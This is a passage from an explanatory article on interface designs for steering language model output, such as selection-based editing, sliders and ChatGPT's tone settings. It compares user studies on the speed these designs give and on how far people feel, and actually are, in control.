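The tasks were too different for a ranking, but an interface evidently doesn't need access to the model's internals to help people. DirectGPT's users finished in 56 seconds on average, versus 1 minute 57 seconds in the chat, and needed about half as many prompts. Textoshop's users also finished each task 55 seconds faster. Three-quarters of DirectGPT's tasks called for changes to particular parts of a text, program or picture, which suits an interface built around selection. Pike's task also called for this kind of change.

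Drosos and colleagues' result is harder to interpret. They left an ordinary chat out of the comparison because an earlier survey had already shown that people wanted more control. Their study therefore shows only that options written for the task work better than fixed ones. Microsoft's *Promptions*, a version of the same design that developers can build on, is based on this comparison.

### Feeling in control and being in control

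The first three results in the table are people's own ratings, and a person can feel in control of something they barely influence. People also seem able to have more influence without feeling more in control. In Bo and colleagues' study, participants first rated their preferences, for example for cheap or expensive presents, and then chatted with four versions of the model. The output matched those preferences moderately well with the slider and hardly at all with prompting alone. But participants did not rate their control significantly higher with the slider, or with either of the other steered versions, than with prompting alone.

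With 14 participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference in how they felt. The measurement also favored the slider. Participants had just placed their preference on a scale from 1 to 10 and could enter nearly the same answer on the slider, whereas in the chat they had to think to mention it.

The two other versions show more clearly that feeling in control can differ from being in control. In one, people chose between pairs of answers before the chat began, and their choices set the steering strength. This version's output matched their preferences best, with a correlation of 0.59, yet the steering strength had almost no relation to what the output expressed. One participant's choices had wrongly set the model to "budget", and they corrected it by repeatedly asking for more luxurious presents, so at least some of the control came from the prompts. The other version had no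 visible control and adjusted the strength according to how satisfied the user's messages sounded. Five of the 14 participants liked it best, one because it let them "just dump my thoughts". Another participant disliked the idea that the chatbot might get their preferences wrong.

People can also credit a control for improvements that came from chance. In Vafa and colleagues' experiment with images, rewriting prompts blindly achieved about half of the improvement that people got from their own attempts. A formality slider connected to nothing would still give Pike a new email each time she moved it. After five tries, she might well find one she liked and credit the slider. She could check by generating several emails at each of two settings, mixing them up, and asking a colleague to sort them by formality. If the colleague can't separate the two groups, the slider has little effect.

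Psychologists call the feeling of causing an outcome a sense of agency. It differs from ownership, the feeling that the finished text is one's own. Some of DirectGPT's users stopped thanking and encouraging the model, as they had in the chat, and one said that it felt "more like a tool", which suggests a stronger sense of agency. But their prompts also shrank from about 20 words to 6, so less of what went into the text was in their own words. Neither that study's questionnaire nor Bo and colleagues' included a question about whether the result felt like the participant's own work. The two feelings may well move in opposite directions, because a writer who gets exactly the right tone from a slider has written none of the sentences. With DirectGPT, Pike could at least select a few words to change and keep the rest of her email as she wrote it.

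### The tone settings in ChatGPT

The controls most people can use today are much coarser. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reports that on 19 December 2025 OpenAI announced ChatGPT controls for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji. Each can be set to more, default or less. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new personality settings let you pick the vibe* expresses a preference for sliders.

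None of the four settings is for formality, and "more" warmth could make Pike's email gushing without making it less stiff. The settings are also standing preferences rather than controls for one piece of text. According to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT "will try to follow" a setting in the current chat and in new ones, alongside the chosen personality, the user's own standing instructions and any saved memories. With so many influences on tone, a user who turns warmth down and sees no change can't easily tell why.

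The menus are also easy to miss. Komando (2026), in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*, thinks most people have never opened them and warns that one other setting can undo their effects without the user noticing. The menus have nothing to drag and don't show which words a setting has changed, so of the five things that seem to make a control feel direct, they offer at most a crude scale and an easy way to switch back.

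### The case for plain language

Maggie Appleton, a designer who has sketched many alternatives to chat, calls the chatbot "the lazy solution" in *Language Model Sketchbook, or Why I Hate Chatbots*, but she concedes that it is flexible, familiar and easy to build. Users of the new interfaces often went back to typing. Eight of the 12 people who tried Malleable Prompting preferred plain prompts for simple, well-defined tasks, and five typed extra requests when no widget covered what they wanted. DirectGPT users typed ordinary prompts to change a whole text, such as putting it in the future tense. Four of Textoshop's 12 users preferred the chat for exploring variations, although tone sliders and a colour wheel might seem ideal for that.

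A menu can't list everything a user might want. Pike may want the email to sound like the one she sent in March, or to avoid reminding Mr Barnes of last year's late delivery. She can say either in one sentence, but a designer is unlikely to have provided a slider for either. Language is also a good way to ask for a control. In Drosos and colleagues' interface, a user can type "I want to control the structure or format of the response" and get a set of buttons that do this.

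Someone also has to decide what each slider means. Bo and colleagues needed every preference to fit on a line between two opposites, so cuisine became a scale from Asian to American food. They acknowledge that this is too simple, but any slider oversimplifies to some degree. A scale from formal to informal puts slang, warmth and short sentences at the informal end, but Pike wants only some of them.

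Making sliders from the user's own words only partly avoids this problem, because Malleable Prompting can also suggest up to three preferences that the user hasn't mentioned, guided by a list that its designers wrote. All 12 participants valued the feature, and one said that revising something is easier than creating it. They used it on 22 of their 24 first prompts and accepted 93 per cent of the suggested words. They changed nothing in 17 of those 22 cases and rejected all the suggestions in only one. The suggestions may have been very good, but a user who accepts nearly all of them is steering towards a target that came partly from the program. Pike, for example, came with one preference and could easily end up with four.
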